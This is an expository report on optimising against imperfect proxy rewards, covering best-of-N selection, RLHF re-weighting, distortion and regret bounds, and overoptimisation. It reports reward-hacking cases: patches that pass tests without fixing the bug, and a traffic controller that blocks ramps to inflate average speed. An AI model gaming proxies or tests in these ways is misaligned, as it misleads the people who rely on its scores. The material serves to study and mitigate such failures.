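# The gain-distortion trade-off in optimising against an imperfect proxy objective

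## What does it mean to optimise a proxy by re-weighting?

Optimising a proxy means choosing outputs by a score that stands in for the quality someone wants. A language model developer cannot have a person grade every answer, so they train a second model to predict the grades and favour answers with high predictions. A programmer who wants a correct bug fix runs a test suite and keeps a fix that passes. Any such score is wrong about some outputs, so choosing by it favours outputs whose scores are too high as well as those whose high scores are accurate. Researchers analyse this as a trade-off between gain, the rise in the average score, and distortion, the distance between the outputs before and after selection.

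The analysis needs three objects. The *reference policy* is the probability distribution over outputs before any selection, for example over the answers a language model might give to one prompt. The *proxy reward* is the available score for each output. The *true reward* is the quality that someone wants but does not observe. Which quality counts as true depends on the purpose. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) lists passing a suite of unit tests as one example of a true reward, but a programmer who wants working software has to treat the same suite as a proxy.

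Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that a measure stops being reliable once people start to aim at it. It grew out of a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart on monetary policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the effect its current name in this field. This report uses *overoptimisation* to mean the stage at which more optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

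### Why the proxy and the true reward differ

Consider first how developers build a reward model, the usual proxy for human preference. They take a trained language model, remove its final layer and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which the question is who the president of South Africa is. One system answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer answer. A standard statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, ties such choices to scores r:

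P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the absolute level of a score carries no information. A single label also doesn't show why an answer was preferred. The preferred answer about South Africa was more accurate, longer and more cautious than the other, so a model could learn from that comparison to reward any of the three. More comparisons narrow this down, but annotators disagree, and their comparisons cover a tiny part of what a language model can write.

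A test suite can be an imperfect proxy simply because it doesn't check everything a correct fix requires. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives a model a bug from a real software project and scores the model's patch with tests from the developers' own fix. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django in which a complete fix has to change both a function that escapes special characters and some later code that handles URLs. A patch that changes only the escaping function passes every test, because no test reaches the URL code.

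Many passing patches are wrong, but the exact share is uncertain. For *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor wrote new tests against every patch that had passed the benchmark's suite. A new test counted only if the model's patch failed it and the developers' patch passed it. The audit overturned 26.8% of the passing patches. However, a patch can behave differently from the developers' patch without being wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an earlier audit, PatchDiff, in which generated tests flagged 260 of 877 plausible patches as behaving differently from the developers' version. The auditors examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

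For a single output, the *error* is the proxy reward minus the true reward. Huang and colleagues condense all the errors for a prompt into one number by averaging their squares over the reference policy:

ε² = E[(proxy reward − true reward)²]

Here and below, E[·] is the average over outputs drawn from the reference policy, and ε is the proxy's root-mean-square (RMS) error. The choice of average matters because an output that the reference policy almost never produces contributes almost nothing to ε, however large the proxy's error on it. Huang and colleagues defend this measure as the most common in the literature, but concede that a tighter notion of error might give less conservative results.

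### Selection as re-weighting

Selecting among a model's outputs cannot produce an output that the model would never have written. It can only change how often each one comes out. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, put this in a general form. Give every output y a weight w(y), zero or positive, and usually larger the higher the proxy reward. The new policy is the reference policy times the weight, divided by the average weight:

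new probability of y = reference probability of y × w(y) / E[w]

The division makes the new probabilities sum to one, so doubling every weight leaves these probabilities unchanged. It is easier to divide once and work with the *normalised weight* v(y) = w(y) / E[w], which averages 1 under the reference policy. An output with v = 2 is twice as likely as before, and one with v = 0.5 is half as likely.

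Suppose a model has four possible outputs, A, B, C and D, and each output's weight is its proxy reward. The proxy is right about A, B and C, but it gives D the maximum reward even though D is worthless.

| Output | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Normalised weight v | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
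| C | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The average weight is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.5, so each v is the proxy reward divided by 0.5. Re-weighting raises the expected proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.625. The expected true reward also rises, but only from 0.4 to 0.425, because half of the probability removed from A goes to D.

Training a model on a proxy is also a form of re-weighting, in the ideal case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust the model to earn a higher proxy reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The exact solution, which real training only approximates, is the reference policy re-weighted by exp(proxy reward / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and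 Veitch, 2024) uses this fact to put RLHF and selection among samples into one family of reward-weighted policies.

### Best-of-N and soft best-of-N

The simplest selection rule in wide use is *best-of-N*, which draws N outputs independently from the reference policy, scores them with the proxy reward, and returns the highest-scoring one. This implicitly re-weights the policy's outputs, although nobody specifies a weight when running it.

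*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact new probabilities for a finite list of outputs with no tied scores. Let F be the reference probability of drawing an output that scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability of drawing one that scores strictly lower. All N draws score no higher than y with probability F^N, and all score strictly lower with probability (F⁻)^N. The winner is y when the first event happens but the second does not, so its new probability is F^N − (F⁻)^N. For output D in the table with N = 4, this gives 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344, more than three times its original probability. The same calculation for all four outputs gives the following averages.

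| N | Probability of D | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.635 | 0.445 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.770 | 0.426 |
| 8 | 0.570 | 0.878 | 0.308 |

The proxy reward increases with N throughout the table, but the true reward is already falling by N = 4 and by N = 8 is lower than with no selection, which is an example of overoptimisation. Other proxies behave differently. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) distinguishes four patterns in the true reward as selection gets stronger: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

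A language model has so many possible answers, each so improbable, that it is usually better to treat the scores as continuous. Suppose there are no ties, and let u be an output's quantile, the share of the reference policy that scores below it. An output at u = 0.9 beats 90% of what the model produces. The quantile of a random draw is uniform on [0,1], whatever the scores themselves look like. Best-of-N returns the draw with the largest quantile, and the largest of N draws lies at or below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, N·u^(N−1). Under the reference policy the density is 1 everywhere, so the ratio of the two densities is the normalised weight:

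v = N·u^(N−1)

There is a direct way to read the formula. Any of the N draws can be the winner, which supplies the factor N, and the other N − 1 draws must all score lower, which supplies u^(N−1). For N = 4:

| Quantile u | v = 4u³ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 4.00 |

The median output is half as likely as before, and the top output is four times as likely. The weight passes 1 at about u = 0.63, so outputs below the 63rd percentile become less likely. No output gets a weight above N. The formula depends only on ranks, so changing the proxy's scores without changing their order leaves best-of-N unchanged.

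The formula does not apply to a pass-or-fail test suite, because nearly every output ties with many others. If a fraction p of the reference policy's outputs pass and best-of-N breaks ties at random, every passing output has v = (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p, where the numerator is the probability that at least one draw passes. Once N is large enough to make a pass nearly certain, further draws change almost nothing.

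*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced *soft best-of-N*, which draws N outputs as before but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(proxy reward / λ). A higher temperature λ makes the scores count less. If two candidates score 0.5 and 0.9 and λ is 0.2, the odds in favour of the higher scorer are exp(0.4 / 0.2), or about 7.4 to 1, so the rule picks it 88% of the time. As λ goes to zero, the rule turns into best-of-N. As λ grows without limit, every candidate becomes equally likely, which gives back the reference policy. Unlike best-of-N, soft best-of-N responds to the size of the gaps between scores as well as to their order.

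For finite N, the weight of an output under soft best-of-N depends on which other outputs are sampled with it, so there is no formula as short as N·u^(N−1). As N grows with λ fixed, the effect of the other samples averages out and the weights approach exp(proxy reward / λ), the same exponential form as in RLHF. Hsu and colleagues call this many-sample limit soft best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues write λ for the inverse of the temperature, so a large λ in their notation means hard selection.

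### The question, and an example to test it on

To raise the expected proxy reward, a selection rule has to put more weight on the highest-scoring outputs. The weights multiply both the real quality of good outputs and the errors in overrated ones, so shifting weight towards the top scores also gives the errors there more influence on the result. If we know only the RMS size of the errors under the reference policy, how far selection can go before the errors outweigh the gains depends on the moments of the weights, which are the averages of their squares and higher powers.

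Throughout, we use an example in which the proxy reward is uniform on [0,1], so an output's score and its quantile are the same number u. This assumption loses little generality for best-of-N, which uses only ranks, so replacing tie-free scores with their quantiles doesn't change the winner. It is a real restriction for soft best-of-N. The proxy equals the true reward for the 99% of outputs with u below 0.99, but the true reward is zero for the top 1%. For example, one in a hundred of a model's answers might use a phrasing or trick that earns nearly full marks from the scorer but is of no use to anyone.

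On that top 1%, the error equals the score, which is between 0.99 and 1, and elsewhere it is zero. The mean squared error is therefore just under 0.01, and the RMS error ε is about 0.1. Under the reference policy, the expected proxy reward is 0.5 and the expected true reward is 0.49, so the fault makes little difference before selection. Someone who inspected a hundred randomly drawn outputs would have a 37% chance of seeing no faulty ones.

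A proxy that overrated every output by exactly 0.1 would have the same RMS error. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a constant error like this doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-N can do no harm, however large N is. In the running example, all of the error is at the top of the ranking, where best-of-N puts the most weight.

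## How do gain and distortion depend on the weights?

Re-weighting changes the average of every quantity attached to an output, including its proxy reward, its true reward and its error. Let X be any such quantity. Its average is E[X] under the reference policy and E[vX] after re-weighting, because each output now comes out v times as often. The normalised weights average 1, so the change is a covariance:

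E[vX] − E[X] = E[vX] − E[v]·E[X] = Cov(v, X)

The true reward is the proxy reward minus the error, so this identity gives both gains:

proxy gain = Cov(v, proxy reward)

true gain = Cov(v, true reward) = proxy gain − Cov(v, error)

Both equations hold exactly for any weights, any distribution of scores and any pattern of errors. Among outputs A to D in the earlier table, only D had an error, and its probability doubled. The average error therefore rose from 0.1 to 0.2. This increase of 0.1 is the covariance, and subtracting it from the proxy gain of 0.125 gives the true gain of 0.025.

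### Which errors do harm

Errors reduce the true gain only if they tend to be larger where the weights are larger. A constant error doesn't reduce it, because its covariance with the weights is zero. Errors that fall as the weights rise make the true gain larger than the proxy gain, as when a grader marks the best answers too harshly.

Best-of-N and soft best-of-N use only proxy scores, so outputs with the same score have the same weight, and only the average error at each score matters. If overestimates and underestimates cancel out at every score, the true gain equals the proxy gain, even if the proxy scores many individual outputs wrongly.

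Random noise doesn't balance out in this way. Outputs can reach the top of the ranking through quality or favourable noise, so the average error rises with the score. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Suppose that true reward and noise are independent and Gaussian, with equal variances. An output that scores two points above average then has, on average, one extra point of true reward and one of noise. Half of the proxy gain is real at every N, so the true reward keeps rising as N grows.

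Best-of-N can lower the true reward only if the average error rises faster than the score over some part of the range, so that outputs with higher scores are worse on average. In the running example, this happens at a score of 0.99, where the true reward drops to zero.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulation in which a controller directs a few autonomous cars among human drivers to reduce total commute time. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes under ordinary driving. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a controller on average speed alone, its cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic moved freely, which raised the average speed, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for long, so this error hardly affects the proxy's accuracy on ordinary driving.

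### How fast the proxy gain grows

For a score that is uniform on [0,1], the average of the highest of N draws is N/(N+1). Subtracting the reference average of 1/2 gives the proxy gain of best-of-N:

proxy gain = N/(N+1) − 1/2 = (N − 1) / (2(N + 1))

The fraction N/(N+1) is also the probability that the best of N outputs scores higher than one more random output, whatever the shape of the score distribution, if ties are impossible. All N + 1 outputs are equally likely to score highest, so the extra output wins with probability 1/(N+1). Beirami and colleagues prove that when outputs can tie and a tie counts as half a win, N/(N+1) is an upper limit on the win rate of best-of-N.

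Gaussian scores have no maximum, so the gain from taking the best of N draws keeps growing with N, but slowly. The probability that a Gaussian score lies more than t standard deviations above its mean falls roughly as exp(−t²/2). The best draw tends to land where this probability is about 1/N, and solving exp(−t²/2) = 1/N gives t = √(2 ln N). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, notes that this expression is an upper bound on the gain for any score whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian, and that the gain grows at this rate if the upper tail is also no lighter than Gaussian.

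| N | Proxy gain, uniform score | Proxy gain, Gaussian score (standard deviations) | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.300 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 0.441 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 256 | 0.496 | 2.83 | 3.33 |
| 1,024 | 0.499 | 3.25 | 3.72 |

With a uniform score, the first three extra draws add 0.3 to the gain, and the next 1,020 add 0.2. With a Gaussian score, going from one draw to two adds 0.56 standard deviations, but going from 512 to 1,024 adds about 0.2. The approximation √(2 ln N) for the expected maximum, in standard deviations, is still about 15% too high at N = 1,024.

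### The most that the errors can cost

Nobody can compute Cov(v, error) without knowing the true reward. However, we can limit it if we know how large the errors are. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of v is E[v²] − 1, because v averages 1, so

|Cov(v, error)| ≤ √(E[v²] − 1) · sd(error)

The standard deviation of the error is at most its RMS value ε, since ε² is the variance plus the square of the mean. This gives a simpler and slightly weaker limit:

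|Cov(v, error)| ≤ ε · √E[v²]

The right-hand side is the loss from distortion, and √E[v²] measures the distortion. Hsu and colleagues write the same quantity as ε√E[w²]/E[w], using unnormalised weights. The two limits hardly differ for large weights, but only the first shows that a constant offset causes no loss.

The first limit is exact when the error is a rising linear function of v, so that it adds most to the outputs that selection favours most. For best-of-N, v = N·u^(N−1), so the shape of this worst-case error depends on N. At N = 4 it rises with the cube of the quantile, and at N = 1,024 it is almost flat until the top 1% of outputs and then climbs steeply. No single proxy has the worst possible error at every N, so the distortion cost plotted against N is an upper limit that different proxies reach at different values of N, and it doesn't predict how any one proxy's losses will grow.

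If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst case for best-of-N is possible only up to a certain N. When the errors average zero, the worst-case error on the top output is ε√(2N − 1). With ε = 0.1, this is 0.56 at N = 16 and passes 1 just after N = 50. No error can exceed 1, so beyond this point the bound is larger than any loss that can occur.

### The moments of best-of-N

The weights of best-of-N have simple moments. For any q ≥ 1,

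E[v^q] = ∫₀¹ N^q · u^(q(N−1)) du = N^q / (q(N − 1) + 1)

Setting q = 2 gives E[v²] = N²/(2N − 1), which is close to N/2 once N is large. The distortion √E[v²] therefore grows like √(N/2), and every doubling of N multiplies it by about 1.4. Subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence, (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). The KL divergence follows from the same weights:

E[v ln v] = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · (ln N + (N − 1) ln u) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

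| N | Distortion √E[v²] | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.87 | 1.84 |
| 256 | 11.3 | 4.55 |
| 1,024 | 22.6 | 5.93 |

From N = 16 to N = 1,024, the distortion rises almost eightfold, while the KL divergence rises only about threefold. The KL divergence is the average of ln v over the new policy, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of v − 1. An output that selection makes 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 to the first average and 999 to the second, each multiplied by the output's new probability. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that, because of this difference, a KL penalty can let a language model drift into nonsensical text that the original model would almost never write.

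KL divergence remains the more common measure, partly because training methods already use it as a penalty. Beirami and colleagues give another reason to keep it small: to preserve abilities of the reference model that the reward doesn't measure. This goal is separate from limiting the harm from errors in the proxy, and a policy with a modest KL divergence can still have a large distortion.

We now compare the distortion cost with the actual loss in the running example, where the proxy is wrong only on the top 1% of outputs and ε is about 0.1.

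| N | Proxy gain | Actual loss, Cov(v, error) | Distortion cost, ε√E[v²] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.029 | 0.150 |
| 16 | 0.441 | 0.138 | 0.286 |
| 128 | 0.492 | 0.711 | 0.798 |
| 1,024 | 0.499 | 0.989 | 2.252 |

The bound is five times too high at N = 4. At N = 128 it is only 12% too high, because the weights are concentrated on roughly the same outputs as the errors. By N = 1,024 best-of-N almost always returns a worthless output, so the loss can't grow further, but the bound keeps rising.

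### Using the correlation instead of the error

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a related bound from the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy. Call this correlation ρ, and assume that it is positive. Let P and T be the proxy and true rewards, each measured in standard deviations from its own mean. The difference P − ρT has variance 1 − ρ², so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its covariance with the weights to √((1 − ρ²)·χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Rearranging gives a lower limit on the true gain in standard deviations:

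Cov(v, T) ≥ (1/ρ) · (Cov(v, P) − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))

The advantage of the correlation over an RMS error is that it doesn't depend on the proxy's zero point or scale. A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, and its scale need not match that of the true reward. The RMS difference between its raw scores and the true reward could therefore be large even if the two agreed on every ranking.

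A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy offers little protection against strong selection. In the running example the correlation is 0.94, although the 1% of outputs with the highest proxy scores are worthless. At N = 4, this correlation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.20, and the actual gain is 0.27. Subtracting the distortion term from the proxy gain gives a weaker lower bound of 0.15. At N = 128, the correlation guarantees only that the true gain is at least −0.30, and the actual gain is −0.22.

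Laidlaw and colleagues state the theorem for agents that act over many steps, where the weights compare how often two policies reach a given situation and take a given action in it. For a single answer to a prompt, this is the same as comparing the probabilities of answers. They propose maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), so the penalty is heavier when the correlation is weaker. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework. The theorem guarantees an improvement in true reward only when the right-hand side is positive. Developers can estimate that side without scoring the new policy's outputs for true quality, provided they have a good estimate of ρ from the reference policy.

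### What ties and repeated outputs change

If no scores are tied, the moments of best-of-N are the same for any score distribution, because the rule uses only ranks. When several outputs share a score and best-of-N breaks ties at random, each of them gets the average of the weights that their ranks would otherwise have had. This averaging reduces both E[v²] and the KL divergence, so with ties the formulas above are upper bounds.

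Many earlier papers treated ln N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues proved that for a finite set of outputs it is only an upper bound, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N can at most make the better one certain, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula exceeds this value from N = 5 and grows without limit as N increases.

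Mroueh extends the result to the chi-squared divergence and other common measures. The proof replaces the scores with exponentially distributed ones in the same order, which makes the divergences easy to calculate. It then uses the fact that merging outcomes can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. Equality holds when scores vary continuously and each score belongs to one output.

The formula is usually close for moderate N because language models write many different answers to most prompts. Roughly, it works as long as best-of-N is unlikely to draw the same answer twice. For a prompt with few plausible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was well above their tighter bound at N of about 20. They used Google's Gemma 9B model, with the model's own log-probability as the reward.

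A rare top output can make the distortion level off and then rise again. In another of their examples, a model has five outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. The KL divergence settles near ln 4, or 1.4, while best-of-N usually returns the second-best output. It then climbs towards ln 10,000, or 9.2, once N is large enough for the samples to include the best one. Over the same range, √E[v²] rises from about 2 to 100. If the proxy is wrong about the rarest output, a developer who stopped measuring at N = 1,000 would see little sign of the risk.

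A pass-or-fail test suite, by contrast, limits how large the weights can get. If 10% of the reference policy's outputs pass, selecting by test results can make an output at most ten times as likely, so √E[v²] can't exceed √10, or about 3.2. Once best-of-N is almost certain to find a passing output, the average error after selection is the average error among the outputs that pass.

### Assumptions about larger and smaller errors

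The RMS error is one summary of the errors among many. Two proxies can have the same RMS error although one makes many small mistakes and the other makes a few enormous ones. Hölder's inequality generalises the Cauchy–Schwarz bound to other summaries. For p > 1, let ε_p be the p-th root of the average of |error|^p, and let q = p/(p − 1), which mathematicians call the conjugate exponent of p. Then the average error after selection satisfies

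E[v · error] ≤ (E[v^q])^(1/q) · ε_p

At p = 2, q is also 2 and the bound is the distortion cost. Hsu and colleagues give the general version in an appendix, where they express the moment of the weights through a family of divergences due to Tsallis, and then set both exponents to 2. Putting in the moments of best-of-N shows how the limit grows:

(E[v^q])^(1/q) = N / (q(N − 1) + 1)^(1/q) ≈ N^(1/p) / q^(1/q)

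The worst-case loss therefore grows as N^(1/p). To see why, suppose the proxy overrates the top 1/N of outputs by s and is right about the rest. Then ε_p = s/N^(1/p), so if we know only ε_p, the error s could be as large as ε_p·N^(1/p). Best-of-N returns one of the overrated outputs about 63% of the time. Higher moments of the error depend more on rare, large mistakes, so knowing that a higher moment is small rules out more of the possible loss.

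If we know only the average absolute error, we have to use the largest weight, which is N, to bound the average error after selection. But if no error exceeds M in size, that average can't exceed M, whatever N is.

An intermediate assumption is that the errors are *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ, meaning roughly that large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian with that standard deviation. All their moments are then finite, and the KL divergence becomes the relevant measure. To derive the bound, let X be the error minus its average. A standard inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan holds for any positive number t:

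E[vX] ≤ (KL + ln E[exp(tX)]) / t

For a sub-Gaussian error, ln E[exp(tX)] is at most σ²t²/2, so the right-hand side is at most KL/t + σ²t/2. Choosing t = √(2·KL)/σ makes this as small as possible and gives

Cov(v, error) ≤ σ√(2·KL)

Mroueh states this inequality for rewards, but it also applies to errors. The following table compares the assumptions. The entries for N = 16 and N = 1,024 are multiples of the measure of error in the first column. In the sub-Gaussian row, the errors average zero.

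| What we know about the errors | What matters about the weights | Growth for best-of-N | N = 16 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Largest weight | N | 16 | 1,024 |
| RMS error ε | √E[v²] | √(N/2) | 2.87 | 22.6 |
| Fourth moment, ε₄ | (E[v^(4/3)])^(3/4) | 0.81·N^(1/4) | 1.63 | 4.56 |
| Sub-Gaussian with parameter σ | KL divergence | about √(2 ln N) | 1.92 | 3.44 |
| Largest error M | Average weight, always 1 | constant | 1 | 1 |

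Apart from the sub-Gaussian row, the multipliers get smaller down the table, while the measures of error they multiply get larger or stay the same. Which row gives the tightest limit for a given proxy therefore depends on N. In the running example, the mean absolute error is 0.01, so at N = 4 the first row limits the average error after selection to 0.04. The RMS row limits it to 0.15, and the actual value is 0.039. At N = 1,024, the limit is 10 from the first row, 2.3 from the RMS row and 1 from the last row, which is almost exactly the actual value.

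The sub-Gaussian inequality also limits the gain, because the proxy gain is a covariance with the same weights. If the proxy scores are sub-Gaussian, no re-weighting can raise their average by more than σ√(2·KL). Mroueh stresses that this limit comes from the scores of the reference policy, so a better algorithm can't overcome it. For Gaussian scores, weights that are exponential in the score reach the limit exactly. Best-of-N comes close, with a gain of 3.25 standard deviations at N = 1,024 against a limit of 3.44. For scores with somewhat heavier tails, which Mroueh calls sub-gamma, the limit has an additional term proportional to the KL divergence. Heavier tails in the true reward raise the possible gain, while heavier tails in the error raise the possible distortion.

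For bounded errors, Mroueh gives a sharper version of the last row. The loss is at most 2M times the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that selection moves from some outputs to others. Best-of-N moves 47% of the probability at N = 4, 78% at N = 16 and 99% at N = 1,024. If the scores are Gaussian and the errors have a fixed maximum size, the gain keeps growing while the loss levels off, so the gain always exceeds the loss once selection is strong enough.

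It is debatable how often errors really have a useful maximum. Mroueh points out that reward models usually end in a linear layer with no upper limit on its output. Laidlaw and colleagues report realistic cases in which the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. Rescaling both rewards to lie between 0 and 1 does guarantee a maximum error of 1, but this is the entire range of the true reward, so the guarantee is nearly empty. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a measure with an adjustable parameter β that runs from the mean squared error to the square of the largest error:

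(1/β) · ln E[exp(β · error²)]

In the running example, the square root of this measure is 0.1 when β is close to zero, 0.73 when β is 10, and 1 in the limit of large β. A larger β gives rare errors more influence, but the bound doesn't determine which β suits a given proxy.

All of these bounds require information about errors on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. In the running example, if a graded random sample contains none of the faulty outputs, every moment of the error estimated from it is zero, and so are all five limits in the table.

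## What do the regret bounds for best-of-N say?

The true gain compares a selection rule with no selection. It doesn't show how much better another rule could have done with the same model. To measure that, theorists pick a *comparison policy*, usually one that concentrates on outputs of high true quality, and calculate the *regret*:

regret = expected true reward of the comparison policy − expected true reward of the policy in use

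Nobody can run the comparison policy in practice, because finding its outputs requires the true reward. It is only a benchmark for measuring regret, which is negative if the policy in use does better.

No rule can meet this standard if the reference policy almost never produces the outputs that the comparison policy favours. *Coverage* is how much probability the reference policy gives to those outputs. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coefficient C = E[v*²], where v* is the normalised weight that turns the reference policy into the comparison policy. C is therefore the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence plus one, and a high C means poor coverage. For example:

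- If the comparison policy draws only from the best 10% of outputs, C = 0.1 × 10² = 10.
- If it always returns one answer that has a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, C = 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000.

On tasks with right and wrong answers, a natural comparison policy is the model restricted to its correct answers. If the model is right with probability p, then C = 1/p.

In the running example, where the top 1% of outputs by proxy reward are worthless, a comparison policy that draws from the outputs with u between 0.89 and 0.99 has an average true reward of 0.94 and a C of 10. A narrower band just below 0.99 would raise the true reward by less than 0.05, while C would grow without limit as the band shrank.

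### A limit for every selection rule

Huang and colleagues first ask how small a regret any rule can guarantee if all we know about the proxy is its RMS error ε. The rule can draw any number of samples and use the proxy reward and reference probability of each one. They find that no rule can guarantee regret smaller than the order of ε√C.

A small example shows where this expression comes from. Suppose the proxy gives every output a score of 0.5, and divide the outputs into ten groups of equal probability. The true reward is 0.5 + δ in one group and 0.5 in the other nine. The mean squared error is δ²/10, so an RMS error of 0.1 allows δ to be 0.316. A rule that uses only proxy scores can't distinguish the better group from the others. It must pick from at least one group no more than a tenth of the time, and that group could be the better one. The rule then gains at most 0.032, while a policy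 that always draws from the better group gains 0.316. This comparison policy has C = 10, and the regret is at least 0.285. With C groups instead of ten, the same argument gives a lower bound of ε√C·(1 − 1/C).

The theorem by Huang and colleagues applies to any reference policy, including those that don't divide neatly into groups. It shows that regret is at least ¼·ε√C for any C from 16 up to the largest value that the reference policy allows. Their proof also uses a constant proxy. If the rule moves far from the reference policy, the true reward may be low on the outputs that the rule favours, and leaving the model unchanged would have been better. If the rule stays close, the true reward may be high on outputs that it rarely selects. The proof allows the true reward to take any real value, including negative values, while the ten-group example keeps it between 0 and 1.

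Extra computation can't get around this limit, because further samples reveal nothing about the true reward.

### What best-of-N can guarantee

Let R be the highest possible reward. Huang and colleagues prove that if N is at least a constant times C·ln(R/ε), best-of-N satisfies

regret ≲ R·C·ln(R/ε)/N + ε√N

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The term that shrinks with N is the sampling cost, which comes from the risk that none of the N samples is as good as the comparison policy's outputs. The term that grows with N is the distortion cost. Best-of-N gives no output a normalised weight above N, so E[v²] can't exceed N. Using the exact value for scores without ties, N²/(2N − 1), would make this term about 30% smaller for large N.

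The proof compares best-of-N with an imaginary selector that has access to the comparison policy. This selector goes through the same N samples in order and accepts each with probability min(v*/M, 1), where v* is the sample's weight and M is a cap. Its output nearly follows the comparison policy, but it returns samples with weights above M too rarely, which affects at most a share C/M of the probability. It may also reject all N samples, with probability roughly exp(−N/M). Setting M to about N/ln(R/ε) makes total rejection very unlikely and limits the missing share to about C·ln(R/ε)/N.

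Best-of-N picks the sample with the highest proxy reward among the N, so its pick has at least as high a proxy reward as the imaginary selector's. The last step converts proxy rewards into true rewards, where proxy errors add about ε√C to the regret for the imaginary selector's picks and at most ε√N for best-of-N's.

The sampling term in the regret bound falls only as 1/N because a comparison policy with a modest C can still concentrate on a few extremely rare outputs. For instance, if it puts 1% of its probability on outputs with a weight of 900 and leaves the rest almost unchanged, C is about 10. The reference policy produces such an output only once in 90,000 samples on average, so the samples in best-of-100 will almost never include one.

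A larger N lowers the sampling cost and raises the distortion cost. Without the constants and the logarithm, the two are equal when R·C/N = ε√N, which gives

best N ≈ (R·C/ε)^(2/3)

regret ≈ (R·C·ε²)^(1/3)

For R = 1 and C = 10, these formulas give the following values.

| RMS error ε | Limit for any rule, ε√C | Best N | Regret of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 22 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 100 | 0.10 |
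| 0.001 | 0.0032 | 464 | 0.022 |

The regret of best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3), so cutting the proxy's error to a tenth lowers this regret by a factor of only 4.6, while the limit for any rule falls by a factor of 10.

The table shows rates, and its entries are not predictions. At ε = 0.1, the logarithm that we dropped is 2.3. Keeping it raises the best N to 38 and the sum of the two terms to 1.2, although no regret can exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. An appendix by Huang and colleagues contains a version with every constant. For a comparison policy whose weights never exceed M, it reads

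regret ≤ R·exp(−N/M) + 2ε√C + ε/2 + ε√N

In the running example, M and C are both 10, and the bound is smallest at N = 22, where it is 1.26. The actual regret of best-of-22 is 0.18. If ε were 0.01, the bound would guarantee that best-of-50 comes within 0.15 of the comparison policy, however the errors were distributed.

### Why best-of-N falls short of the limit

Huang and colleagues show that the gap between ε^(2/3) and ε is not a weakness of the proof, by constructing problems on which best-of-N does as badly as the bound allows, apart from constants and logarithms. For any ε up to 1/4 and any N above some constant, they describe a reference policy and two rewards for which C is small and the regret is at least of order ε√N. The harmful errors are on rare outputs that best-of-N is likely to draw only when N is large.

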